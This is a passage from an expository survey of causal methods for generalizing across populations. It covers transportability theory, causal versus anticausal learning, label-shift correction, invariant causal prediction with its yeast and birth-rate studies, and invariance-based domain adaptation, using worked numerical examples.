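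Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complained that the usual way of combining studies, a weighted average, amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". By 2016 Bareinboim and Pearl had extended the theory to sources that allow experiments on only some of the variables, and they wrote that external validity could be considered "solved". Their claim is true of the mathematical problem, in which the causal diagram is given.

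### Transporting a prediction

Most of the theory concerns the effects of actions, but part of the 2011 paper deals with ordinary prediction. A statistical relation, such as the probability of a disease given a symptom, is *observationally transportable* if we can compute it for the target from full data on the source, data on some chosen variables in the target, and the diagram. The aim is to save effort, since anyone who measured everything in the target could estimate the relation directly.

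In the paper's example, the task is to predict one variable from another without measuring either in the target. Here it is with a medical story and invented numbers. Age affects exposure to a toxin, exposure causes a disease, and the disease and age together determine whether a patient has a symptom. The only marker points at exposure. The joint distribution in the target is then

P(age) × P*(exposure | age) × P(disease | exposure) × P(symptom | disease, age),

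and only the second factor needs new data. Half the people in each population are old. The disease strikes 50 percent of those exposed and 10 percent of the rest. Among the old, 90 percent of people with the disease and 30 percent of people without it have the symptom. Among the young, the figures are 60 and 10 percent.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Young people exposed | 20% | 20% |
| Old people exposed | 20% | 70% |
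| Young people with the disease | 18% | 18% |
| Old people with the disease | 18% | 38% |
| Probability of disease given the symptom | 45% | 63% |

A hospital in the target population could update its predictions using only records of age and exposure, without new diagnoses. The standard assumption of covariate shift would not have worked, because the probability of disease given the symptom changes. The other standard assumption, label shift, would also have failed, because the people with the disease are now older and the share of them with the symptom rises from 75 to 80 percent.

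Pearl and Bareinboim note that transportability theory resembles domain adaptation. But domain adaptation has to learn from data how the two populations differ, while in transportability theory the researcher specifies this in the diagram. The researcher could not tell from records of age and exposure whether the toxin had also become more harmful, but rules that out by leaving the marker off the disease in the diagram.

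The paper did not treat prediction systematically. A machine-learning method called graph surgery later used selection diagrams, and *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) built on transportability theory to analyze prediction in new domains.

### Where does the diagram come from?

The main objection to the theory is that researchers rarely know the diagram and cannot test it with data from the source. Suppose many old New Yorkers take another medicine that weakens the treatment, lowering its average effect among old New Yorkers from 0.30 to 0.20. The true average effect in New York is then 0.18. The age formula still gives 0.26, which is further off than the unadjusted 0.20 from Los Angeles, and the trial data would not reveal the error.

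Observations from the target population can reveal some errors, but not all. For example, if nobody has recorded age, data on treatment, outcome and language skill cannot show whether a city's residents are older or learn the language sooner.

In 2014 Pearl and Bareinboim conceded that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph. But they argued that nobody can justify carrying a result from one population to another without such knowledge, and that avoiding formal methods only hides the assumptions. Bareinboim had already argued this in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), an exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. When a commenter asked where anyone would get a graph of hundreds of variables, Bareinboim answered that a researcher who doesn't know the structure can connect every variable to every other,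 and is then no more ignorant than the users of other methods. He admitted that such a graph is "not very useful for inference".

The reply is right that a doctor who uses the Los Angeles figure in New York is also making a hidden assumption, that nothing relevant differs between the cities. But the reply doesn't provide the missing knowledge or answer the commenter's further question about how much the conclusions change if one arrow is wrong.

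Gelman preferred *hierarchical models*, which estimate an effect in each of several populations and pull the estimates towards their common average, more strongly if the populations seem to vary little. Such a model always gives an estimate for a new city. Bareinboim challenged its supporters to show, on the language example, how it would determine when transport is possible. Gelman replied that he found real applications more convincing than toy examples. His approach assumes that the new city resembles the others about as much as they resemble one another. A trial in only one city also provides no data on how much cities vary.

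Some researchers have tried to rely on less prior knowledge. Bareinboim and Pearl suggested that algorithms for learning causal graphs from data could help to draw the diagram. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposed a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets, such as age in the Los Angeles trial, when the graph is unknown.

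## Causal and anticausal learning, 2012

Transportability theory starts from a diagram of all the relevant variables, which researchers rarely have. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues asked how much follows from knowing only whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. They wanted to include invariances that they thought transportability theory could not express, such as a function that stays the same while the noise changes.

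*Causal learning* predicts an effect from its cause, as when a model predicts how a cell will splice a genomic sequence. *Anticausal learning* predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf's group classed handwritten digit recognition as anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7, for example, produces the image. They thought anticausal problems were very common in machine learning, although predicting backwards may seem unnatural.

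### Independence of cause and mechanism

The argument depends on the *independence of cause and mechanism*, the assumption that the distribution of the cause, P(cause), contains no information about the mechanism, P(effect | cause), and vice versa. If one changes, we have no reason to expect the other to change.

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, illustrates this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, but in both countries the air gets colder with height in much the same way. The example shows two kinds of independence. The first is the autonomy that Haavelmo described, since moving the stations uphill would not alter the physics. The second is about information, since a list of the stations' altitudes does not reveal how fast the temperature falls with height. The second kind led to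 a new prediction. Both kinds hold between distributions, even though the variables, altitude and temperature, are strongly correlated.

In the opposite direction, this independence usually fails. Suppose the causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the effect is the square of the cause. The causes would be spread evenly whatever the function was, so their distribution gives no information about it. But the effects crowd together near zero, where the square function is flattest, and half of them lie below 0.25. The share of effects below e is √e, which is also the rule for recovering the cause from the effect. Someone who knew that the causes were evenly spread, and that larger causes have larger effects, could learn the rule from the effects alone.

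The assumption is plausible for a law of physics but less so where people are involved. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a teacher who adapts questions to the students, so that the distribution of questions contains information about how the students will answer. An unrecorded common cause can also violate the independence assumption.

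### Which shift to expect

Let X be the input and Y the label. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and we have no reason to expect it to change when P(X) does. We should therefore expect covariate shift.

If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), so when the labels' frequencies change, we should expect label shift. The probability of a label given the input then changes, but Bayes' rule supplies the new value:

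P*(y | x) = P(x | y) P*(y) / Σ P(x | k) P*(k),

where the sum runs over all labels k. We don't need a model of the images to use this. It is enough to multiply the classifier's old probability for each label by P*(y)/P(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of 1s and 7s, and gives a messy digit a 70 percent chance of being a 7. In a new batch, 1s are nine times as common as 7s. The odds of a 7 fall from 7 : 3 to 7 : 27, so the probability is now about 21 percent.

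In an anticausal problem, a change in P(X) could come from a change in P(Y) or in P(X | Y), and the two need different corrections. Schölkopf and colleagues sketched ways to tell them apart if the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. Such an *additive noise model* usually fits the data in only one direction, so it can sometimes show which variable is the cause. The main exception is a linear function with Gaussian noise, which fits equally well in both directions.

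### Estimating the shift

The Bayes correction requires the new label frequencies, which are unknown if the new data have no labels. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, estimated them by matching distributions. Let w(y) = P*(y)/P(y) be the weight for label y. A *kernel*, a measure of similarity between examples, implicitly turns each input into a long list of features. Let m(y) be the average list for training inputs with label y, and m* the average for the new inputs. The method chooses the weights that minimize

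‖ Σ w(y) P(y) m(y) − m* ‖².

The method searches for the mix of labels that would make the training inputs look like the new ones. This avoids estimating the distribution of the inputs, which is very hard for images. But the method compares every pair of training examples, and its running time grows with the cube of their number. Lipton and colleagues could not run it on more than about 8,000 examples.

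Their own estimator, which the pneumonia example introduced, compares only a classifier's outputs. Let C be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out training examples that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let b list the shares of new inputs that it puts in each class. Under label shift, b = Cw, so the estimated weights are

w = C⁻¹b.

In the pneumonia example, the weight is about 83 for patients with the disease and 0.92 for the rest. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C is invertible. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes, their separate frequencies can't be estimated, and if it barely can, the estimate is very noisy. In tests on handwritten digits with artificial label shifts, the error of Lipton's estimator fell faster with more data than that of the kernel method. After submitting the paper, his group learned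 that epidemiologists had used a similar correction for imperfect screening tests since 1966.

Both estimators fail if P(X | Y) also changes, so Zhang's group also considered *conditional shift*, in which P(X | Y) changes but P(Y) does not, and *generalized target shift*, in which both change. They had to limit how P(X | Y) could change, because otherwise many different changes could explain the same unlabeled inputs. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues looked for features whose distribution given the label stays the same after shifting and rescaling. A scanner that makes every X-ray brighter by the same amount would cause such a change, but one that blurs only the signs of disease would not.

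### The prediction about unlabeled data

In *semi-supervised learning*, the learner has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled inputs from the same distribution. A hospital might have 100 scans with a diagnosis and 10,000 without. The extra scans improve the estimate of P(X), but the hospital wants to know P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues argued that the extra inputs may help if Y causes X but are useless if X causes Y, because P(X) then contains no information about P(Y | X).

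Suppose a disease raises the level of some protein in the blood. Measurements from thousands of undiagnosed patients may form a low and a high cluster. A few diagnoses are then enough to show which cluster contains the sick patients, and the unlabeled data show where to draw the line between the clusters. Researchers had already justified semi-supervised methods by assuming that inputs in the same cluster share a label, or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. Schölkopf's group pointed out that such assumptions link P(X) to P(Y | X), as we should expect in anticausal problems.

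The claim that unlabeled data are useless in causal problems is too strong, because they can improve predictions from an overly simple model even if they reveal nothing about the mechanism. If we fit a straight line to a curve, for example, the best line depends on where most of the inputs lie, and unlabeled inputs can show us that.

### The meta-analysis

To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction and compared the published results, without running new experiments.

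| Data | Comparison | Causal datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark classification datasets | 11 semi-supervised methods against two ordinary classifiers, with 100 labeled examples | 1 | No significant gain on the causal dataset, gains on most anticausal or confounded ones |
| 26 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection | Six classifiers, with and without self-training | 3 | No significant gain on the causal datasets, gains on several anticausal or confounded ones |
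| 31 regression datasets | One regression method, with and without unlabeled data | 9 | Usually little gain on the causal datasets (p = 0.6523), lower error on all 7 anticausal ones (p = 0.0156) |

The UCI comparison is cleaner than the one with eight benchmarks. In *self-training*, a classifier labels new inputs and then learns from those labels, so without unlabeled data it is the same as the ordinary classifier. In the benchmark study, two differences could have affected the results: the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the ordinary ones, and they could use the test inputs during training.

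The main weakness is that the researchers sorted the datasets themselves and called their sorting of the classification datasets subjective. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one input was an effect of the label or shared an unrecorded cause with it. Only one of the eight datasets and three of the 26 were causal, so sorting a few differently could have changed the overall result. They did sort the regression datasets before analyzing the results.

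The p-values are also weaker evidence than they may seem. With seven datasets, 0.0156 (2/2⁷) is the smallest value the two-sided test can produce, and it means only that the error fell in all seven. The value of 0.6523 for the nine causal datasets does not show that unlabeled data had no effect on them, and neither p-value comes from a test of whether the two groups differ.

### Tests on language data

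Jin and colleagues, including Schölkopf, did compare causal and anticausal tasks directly. They collected published results on language tasks and classified each task by whether the input or the label came first when people created the data. Summarization is causal, because someone reads an article and then writes the summary. Predicting a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion came first. Semi-supervised learning improved scores by an average of 0.04 points across 55 causal results and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011).

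They also expected models with a small labeled dataset from a new domain to adapt more easily in causal tasks, where the mechanism should stay the same. The average gain from adaptation was 5.18 points in 22 causal results and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

Both differences are consistent with the theory, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Typical causal tasks, such as parsing and summarization, require long, structured outputs, while opinion classification needs a single label. The researchers also warned of selection bias in the published results.

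An experiment with a simple cipher avoids some of these problems because it uses the same pairs of texts in both directions. Jin's group replaced each letter of English sentences with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added random errors to whichever text was to be the effect. Unlabeled data raised a standard translation score by 2 to 4 points when the model predicted the effect and by 38 points when it predicted the cause. Part of this gap may come from the design, because a model that predicts the effect has to reproduce unpredictable errors, which limits its score.

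The group tested the independence assumption itself on human translations. If the assumption holds, compressing the original first and then the translation given the original should take less space than compressing them in the reverse order. This was true for five of six datasets, all except the text translated from French into English.

### Theory from 2022 on

The 2012 paper proved no theorems. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast the error falls when the learner has m labeled examples from the source and n unlabeled inputs from the target. In the table, k is the number of possible inputs, c is the number of possible labels, and the error is the learner's error minus that of the best possible predictor.

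| Direction | What differs in the target | Error falls in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Nothing, or only P(X) | k/m |
| X causes Y | P(Y \| X) | Does not fall to zero |
| Y causes X | Nothing | (c + 1)/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Only P(Y) | 1/n + c/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Only P(X \| Y) | c/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Y causes X | Both | (c + 1)/n |

The number of unlabeled inputs, n, appears in every anticausal row and in no causal one, as predicted in the 2012 paper. In the last row, unlabeled data are enough even though nothing carries over from the source. This result requires that the researcher know the general form of the distributions and that only one set of parameters fit the unlabeled data.

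With a single yes-or-no symptom, the second condition fails. If 18 percent of patients cough, it could be that 10 percent are sick, and that 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy cough. It could also be that 20 percent are sick, and that 50 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy cough. We can't distinguish between these explanations using unlabeled records, no matter how many we have. Even when the data form clear clusters, we need other information to know which cluster is which.

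In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) describe the work by Wu's group as a proof of the 2012 conjecture for a class of parametric models. But Wu's group assumed that cause and mechanism are independent, so the proof doesn't show how often real data satisfy that assumption.

In many real problems, the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) combined the two under covariate shift, using the effects to learn from unlabeled data. Moore's group extended the analysis to inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the label but share an effect with it. Suppose smoking causes a lung disease, the disease causes a cough, and pollen causes coughing too. Unlabeled records of smoking or pollen alone don't help predict the disease, but records that also include the cough can, because how often smokers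 cough at a given pollen level depends partly on how many of them are sick. To use this, the researcher has to know the causal graph, not just whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

### Does the image cause the label?

Researchers disagree about the causal direction even in image classification. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that the writer's intended digit causes the image. Lipton and colleagues similarly treat recognition tasks as anticausal, because objects cause what a camera records.

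*Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric takes the opposite view. He argues that most supervised learning imitates people who looked at a picture and then wrote down a label, so the image causes the label. Datasets often combine several people's judgments, which makes the label almost a fixed function of the image. Irma concludes that P(Y | X) is then often stable, which would explain why ordinary training works so well. It could still fail if the new images look unlike any in the training data, or if there are too few examples. She adds that some labels do not come from the image. For example, the label for an X-ray may be the result of a biopsy.

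The two views lead to different predictions about transfer. Suppose wolves and coyotes are equally common in one park, and a certain kind of blurry photograph shows a wolf half the time. In a second park there are nine coyotes for every wolf. If the labels come from radio collars, the probability that such a photograph is labeled "wolf" falls from 50 to 10 percent, and the Bayes correction is right. If they come from annotators who see only the picture and follow the same guidelines in both parks, the probability stays at 50 percent, and the correction would make predictions of their labels worse. But anyone counting the wolves in the second park needs the 10 percent figure, however the training data were labeled. For clear photographs the two views agree, because the label is certain either way.

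Schölkopf's view also implies that unlabeled images should help train a classifier, while Eric's implies that they should not. Moore and colleagues note that semi-supervised methods that implicitly assume an arrow from label to features work well on images. This favors Schölkopf's view, but it doesn't refute Eric's account of where labels come from. People probably learned to tell wolves from coyotes by seeing many animals, so how they label pictures depends on what animals look like. In that case, unlabeled images could help even if every label came from an annotator.

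By the rule that Jin's group used for language, the causal direction would depend on how each dataset was collected. The label comes first if researchers ask volunteers to write a 7, but the image comes first if they collect old envelopes and pay people to read the digits. A model's users may not know which of these happened, and many datasets mix the two.

Knowing the causal direction would not be enough to correct the error on the cow at the beach. If the animal causes the image, P(X | Y) has changed because cows now appear against sand, so reweighting the classes would not help. If the image causes the label, the shift is close to covariate shift, but the model has seen too few cows on sand. In both cases, the model would have to separate the parts of the image that reliably indicate a cow from those that do not.

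## Invariant causal prediction, 2015–2018

Transportability theory needs a causal diagram, and the corrections for causal and anticausal learning need at least the direction of causation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, tried to learn from the data which inputs are causes. If causal relations are autonomous in Haavelmo's sense, the relation between a label and its direct causes should be the same in every environment. They therefore searched for sets of inputs with such a stable relation to the label and inferred the causes from those sets. Their method is usually called *invariant causal prediction*, or ICP.

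### The assumption

Most of the paper deals with linear models. It assumes that in every environment

Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + noise,

where the sum runs over the inputs in some set S*. The intercept μ, the coefficients γₖ and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the inputs in S*. The distribution of the inputs can change in any way.

The label's direct causes form such a set if no intervention acts on the label itself and no unrecorded factor affects both the label and its causes. The researcher has to know which environment each data point came from, but not what changed between environments. This is useful in biology, for example, where an experiment that switches off one gene may also disturb others.

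### The procedure

ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that the test rejects at some level α, such as 5 percent.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every remaining subset. If no subset remains, return the empty set.

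Peters and colleagues proposed two tests. One fits the regression to all environments but one, then checks whether its errors in the remaining one are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

We can run the procedure by hand on the pollutant (X1), the illness (Y) and the symptom (X2), this time with the same noise in the illness everywhere:

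X1 = noise with variance v

Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

In town A, v is 1. In town B, exposure to the pollutant varies more, and v is 4. In town C, v is 1 again, but a drug reverses the symptom, so that X2 = −Y + noise. With unlimited data, the regressions are:

| Inputs | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 |
| X1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
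| X2 | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 | weight −0.67, error 0.67 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and −0.5, error 0.5 |

With data from A and B only, the sets {X1} and {X1, X2} pass the test. We can't tell which is the set of causes, but both contain X1, so ICP returns X1. With data from A and C only, the empty set and {X1} pass. They have no input in common, so ICP returns nothing. With data from all three towns, only {X1} passes.

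The data from Town C show that the symptom is not a cause, but they provide no evidence that the pollutant is one. To find a cause, we need an environment that changes a variable that affects the label, directly or indirectly.

### The guarantee

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything ICP returns is a true cause. The proof is short. The hypothesis that S* is invariant is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the remaining subsets, and any input that appears in all of them must be in S*. Hence

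P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(S* not rejected) ≥ 1 − α.

ICP may test thousands of subsets, but it needs no correction for multiple testing, because only the test of S* has to be correct. As long as ICP keeps S*, wrongly keeping another subset can only remove inputs from the output, and wrongly discarding one can only add true causes.

With a single environment, there is nothing to compare the label's distribution with, so the empty set is invariant and the output is empty, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. Adding environments can enlarge the output but not shrink it, as long as they satisfy the assumption and there is enough data. A set that is invariant across five environments is also invariant across any three of them, so a new environment can eliminate subsets but not restore them. The fewer subsets remain, the more inputs they can have in common. With limited data, however, splitting the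 same sample into more environments leaves fewer examples in each and makes the tests less sensitive.

A method that never returned anything would also satisfy the theorem, so it matters how often ICP finds the causes. Peters and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, ICP finds all the causes in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for every input, some environment changes only that input's mechanism, shifting its mean or variance. Intervening on a single cause is enough to find them all if that cause is directly affected by all the others and affects none of them, unless effects happen to cancel exactly.

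Thwaites (2016), in *Discussion of 'Causal inference by using invariant prediction'*, asked how likely it is that interventions of an unknown nature are of these convenient kinds, and warned that the method may be of limited use if no other kinds work. In a reply published with the journal version of *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen pointed out that the protection against false causes holds for any interventions that leave the label alone. This is correct, but it doesn't show how often the method will find anything.

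### Simulations

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings, each with 1,000 datasets. Each setting had a random linear model with Gaussian noise and between 5 and 40 variables, and each dataset had one environment without interventions and one with them. The other methods included ordinary regression, searches for the best-fitting causal graph, and LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from non-Gaussian noise.

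ICP reported at least one false cause in no more than 5 percent of datasets, as intended. Every other method did so in 40 percent or more of datasets in some settings. But LiNGAM recovered the exact set of causes most often in 54 settings, compared with 23 for ICP and 14 for a graph search that used a list of the intervened variables. LiNGAM's success is surprising because the method relies on non-Gaussian noise, and the noise in each environment was Gaussian. Pooling two environments makes the combined noise non-Gaussian, although no theory justifies using LiNGAM in this way.

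Someone who wants the best guess at the full set of causes might therefore prefer LiNGAM, but ICP is the better choice when avoiding false causes matters most. ICP's count also includes cases where the label had no causes and an empty answer was correct.

### The yeast experiment

Simulated data satisfy most of the assumptions by design. For a harder test, Peters and colleagues used activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other consisted of 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked a different gene.

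They treated each gene in turn as the label and asked which other genes affect it. They checked each predicted cause in the strain that lacked that gene, having kept that strain out of the training data. They counted a prediction as correct if the label gene's activity in that strain fell within the lowest or highest 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. A random guess meets this standard 9.2 percent of the time.

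ICP found eight significant effects, and six were correct. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Only one or two of each competing method's top eight predictions were correct, no better than chance. LiNGAM was not included in the comparison because running it on so many genes was not feasible. Bühlmann later reported results for a version of ICP that ranks its predictions by their stability: the first five were correct, as were seven of the first nine.

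The researchers had to make several choices to get this result. They could not test every subset of 6,169 genes, so they used a regression method called boosting to select ten candidates for each label gene and tested subsets of at most three. They also ignored a label gene unless at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. They then varied these choices:

| Test and selection method | p-value above 0.1 | p-value above 0.01 |
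|---|---|---|
| Pooled errors, boosting | 6 of 8 (75%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Pooled errors, lasso | 5 of 8 (63%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Left-out environment, boosting | 3 of 4 (75%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Left-out environment, lasso | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Every version beat chance by a wide margin, though the 100 percent comes from a single prediction. With the faster test and boosting, the looser threshold added three correct effects and ten false ones, so requiring a good fit matters a great deal.

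The two errors among the original eight are worrying because the researchers had set the significance level so that, if the assumptions held, the chance of even one false effect in the whole analysis would be at most 1 percent. They suggested several explanations besides bad luck, including hidden variables, nonlinear effects, deletions that disturbed other parts of the network, and true effects that their check had missed.

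ICP also found very few of the strong effects between genes in these data. At a rate of 9.2 percent, more than 800,000 gene pairs have such an effect, though many are indirect. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a few promising experiments than to mapping a gene network.

### Environments from ordinary records

Researchers can also create environments by splitting a dataset on a variable that the label does not affect. Peters and colleagues divided 4,739 American high-school pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived farther away. The label was whether the pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. The 13 recorded attributes gave 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes had an effect whose 90 percent confidence interval excluded zero. A high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father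 without a degree made it less likely.

In the discussion printed with the journal version, Thomas Richardson and James Robins objected that this analysis assumes no hidden common causes, although one would expect some in such data. They added that groups formed after the fact may depend on hidden factors. For example, families who value education may choose to live near a college.

### The nonlinear version

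Linear tests can break the guarantee if the true relations are curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, constructed an example, which we can again tell as pollutant, illness and symptom:

Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise

X2 = Y − X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise

Both noise terms have the same variance, and the environments differ in X1. The best prediction of Y from both inputs is X1 + 0.5·X2, because the squared terms cancel. This is the only invariant linear regression, so linear ICP returns both the pollutant and the symptom, even though the symptom is an effect of Y. The squared terms cancel only if the equations are finely tuned. More often, curved relations make the test reject every subset, so the output is empty.

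The nonlinear version tests whether the label is independent of the environment given the inputs in the subset. No such test can both control its false positive rate and detect violations without further assumptions about the data, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared several. They recommend fitting a flexible model to the pooled data and testing whether its prediction errors have the same distribution in each environment.

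In simulations, the tests kept false selections close to or below 5 percent, but they often missed causes. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of inputs it shared with the true set by the number in either set. The average score was at most about a third for a label with one cause, and about a tenth for a label with three. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 examples lowered the score for one label, because small errors in the fitted model became statistically significant and the test then rejected the true causes.

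The group also applied the method to birth rates, with continents as the environments and nine candidate causes. Three subsets passed:

- mortality under the age of five
- infant mortality, imports and the urban share of the population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

The subsets that passed have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing. Yet each contains infant or under-five mortality, which are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues also report *defining sets*, minimal sets that share at least one variable with every subset that passed. If the assumptions hold, each defining set contains at least one true cause with probability 1 − α. Infant and under-five mortality together form one of the seven defining sets here.

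As a check, they left out each continent in turn and predicted how its countries' birth rates changed from 1973 to 2008. ICP's prediction intervals, designed to contain the true change 80 percent of the time, did so for 88 percent of countries. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, used all nine variables, and its intervals contained the true change for 61 percent. ICP's intervals are typically much wider, however, because they cover the predictions of every subset that passed. The analysis also assumes that continents affect birth rates only through the nine variables, which the researchers admit is debatable.

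### Long searches and empty answers

The number of subsets doubles with every input, so 30 inputs have more than a billion. The search can stop early if the subsets that have passed share no input, as when the empty set passes, because the output must then be empty. To find a cause, however, ICP may have to test every subset. Selecting candidate inputs first, as in the yeast experiment, makes the search feasible but can exclude a true cause. If that happens with probability at most α, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

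Empty answers are common, and the subsets that passed help explain them. If the empty set passed, the environments may be too similar, the sample may be too small, or the label may have no causes among the inputs. If no subset passed, an assumption is probably wrong. Someone who only wants to predict the label can still use a subset that passed, even when the intersection is empty, as later domain adaptation methods did.

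### When the assumptions fail

Peters and colleagues argue that ICP usually avoids naming variables that are not causes, even when its assumptions are broken. If a broken assumption makes the test reject the set of true causes, the test will often reject every other subset too, and the output is then empty. They prove that if some other subset passes, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of the label, as long as the tests are perfect. The proof also requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel.

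When a hidden variable affects both a direct cause and the outcome, ICP can miss the direct cause and return an indirect one. Suppose that living near a gym leads people to exercise more, which improves their health, and that unrecorded motivation affects both exercise and health. The towns differ only in how far people live from a gym. The relation between exercise and health varies between towns, because people who exercise despite living far from a gym are unusually motivated. The relation is stable once distance is included as a predictor. The subsets that pass are {distance} and {distance, exercise}, so ICP returns distance, the only variable in both, and misses exercise.

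Joris Mooij, another discussant, noted that ICP does not need to assume faithfulness if there are no hidden common causes, a potentially large advantage over most methods of this kind. But he thought both assumptions probably often fail in practice.

A change in the label's noise is enough to make ICP's output empty. In the original version of the pollutant example, the noise in the illness differs between environments. The regression on the pollutant keeps the same coefficient but its error doubles, so ICP rejects it along with every other subset. Bühlmann suggests testing only the coefficients in such cases. The regression on the pollutant would then pass, but the empty set would too, because the average severity of the illness is the same in both environments. The output would therefore still be empty. If average exposure to the pollutant also differed between the environments, ICP with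 this test would return the pollutant. To choose this test, however, the researcher has to know that the noise may have changed while the coefficients did not.

One bad environment can therefore hide a relation that holds in all the others, as the discussant Hansen objected. He asked for a method that could find approximately invariant relations. Zhao, Zheng, Hastie and Tibshirani similarly complained that what Peters and colleagues called robustness also limits the method's use in practice. They tried ICP on data about 11 signaling proteins. For nine, it rejected every subset. For the other two, it reported three causal links, only one of which was already known. An earlier analysis of the same data had recovered 15 known links.

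Peters and colleagues replied that some of the environments might include interventions on the label. They recommended running ICP on each pair of environments and combining the causes found, with a correction for the number of pairs. ICP will usually find no causes in a pair where the label was intervened on, but it can still find them in other pairs. They reported that the results of this approach agreed reasonably well with what biologists believe about the proteins.

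In *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2016) found the method's caution very appealing. Researchers usually can't check a causal claim with the data that suggested it, so they have good reason to prefer an empty answer to a wrong one.

ICP can name a false cause, rather than returning none, when selection into the dataset depends on the label. Suppose we use ICP to find the causes of pneumonia, but have records only from a hospital that admits people with pneumonia or a broken leg, two unrelated conditions. Patients without a broken leg must have pneumonia, while few of those with a broken leg do. This relation is the same in a ski resort and in a city, though broken legs are more common in the resort, so ICP would conclude that a broken leg prevents pneumonia. Peters and colleagues conceded that such a result would be wrong about interventions, but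 noted that the predictions stay valid wherever hospitals admit patients in the same way.

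## Causal domain adaptation, 2015–2019

A variable mistaken for a cause, like the broken leg in the hospital example, can still be a useful predictor. Several groups therefore kept the idea of invariance but aimed to predict well in a new environment rather than to find causes.

Bühlmann writes this aim as a search for the coefficients b with the smallest worst-case error:

min over b of max over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²],

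where F is the set of all environments in which someone may use the predictor, most of them unobserved. If F is smaller than the set of all environments that leave the label's mechanism alone, another rule may be better than the causal coefficients. The four methods in this section make different assumptions about F.

### Covariate shift for some of the inputs

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) weakened the covariate shift assumption by assuming only that the distribution of the label given some subset S of the inputs, called an *invariant set*, stays the same across domains. The label's direct causes can form such a set, but other subsets can too.

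Data from the training environments, no matter how many there are, can show only whether P(Y | X_S) is the same in all of them, so the researchers have to assume that it will also be the same in the new environment. They call this a strong assumption, but they believe that nothing useful can be proved about domain generalization without one of this type.

The main theorem of "Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning" (Rojas-Carulla et al., 2018) concerns the rule f_S, which predicts the average label given a subset S of the inputs. Of all continuous prediction rules, f_S has the smallest worst-case squared error over the environments where P(Y | X_S) is the same as in training.

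This is because, for any such environment Q, there is a second environment P with the same joint distribution of the label and the inputs in S, but with all other inputs drawn independently of them. P also belongs to the class, since P(Y | X_S) is unchanged. In P the other inputs contain no information about the label, so no rule has lower error than f_S. The error of f_S is the same in P as in Q, because f_S ignores the other inputs. Any other rule therefore has at least as much error in P as f_S has in Q. Since this holds for every Q, no rule has a lower worst-case error than f_S.

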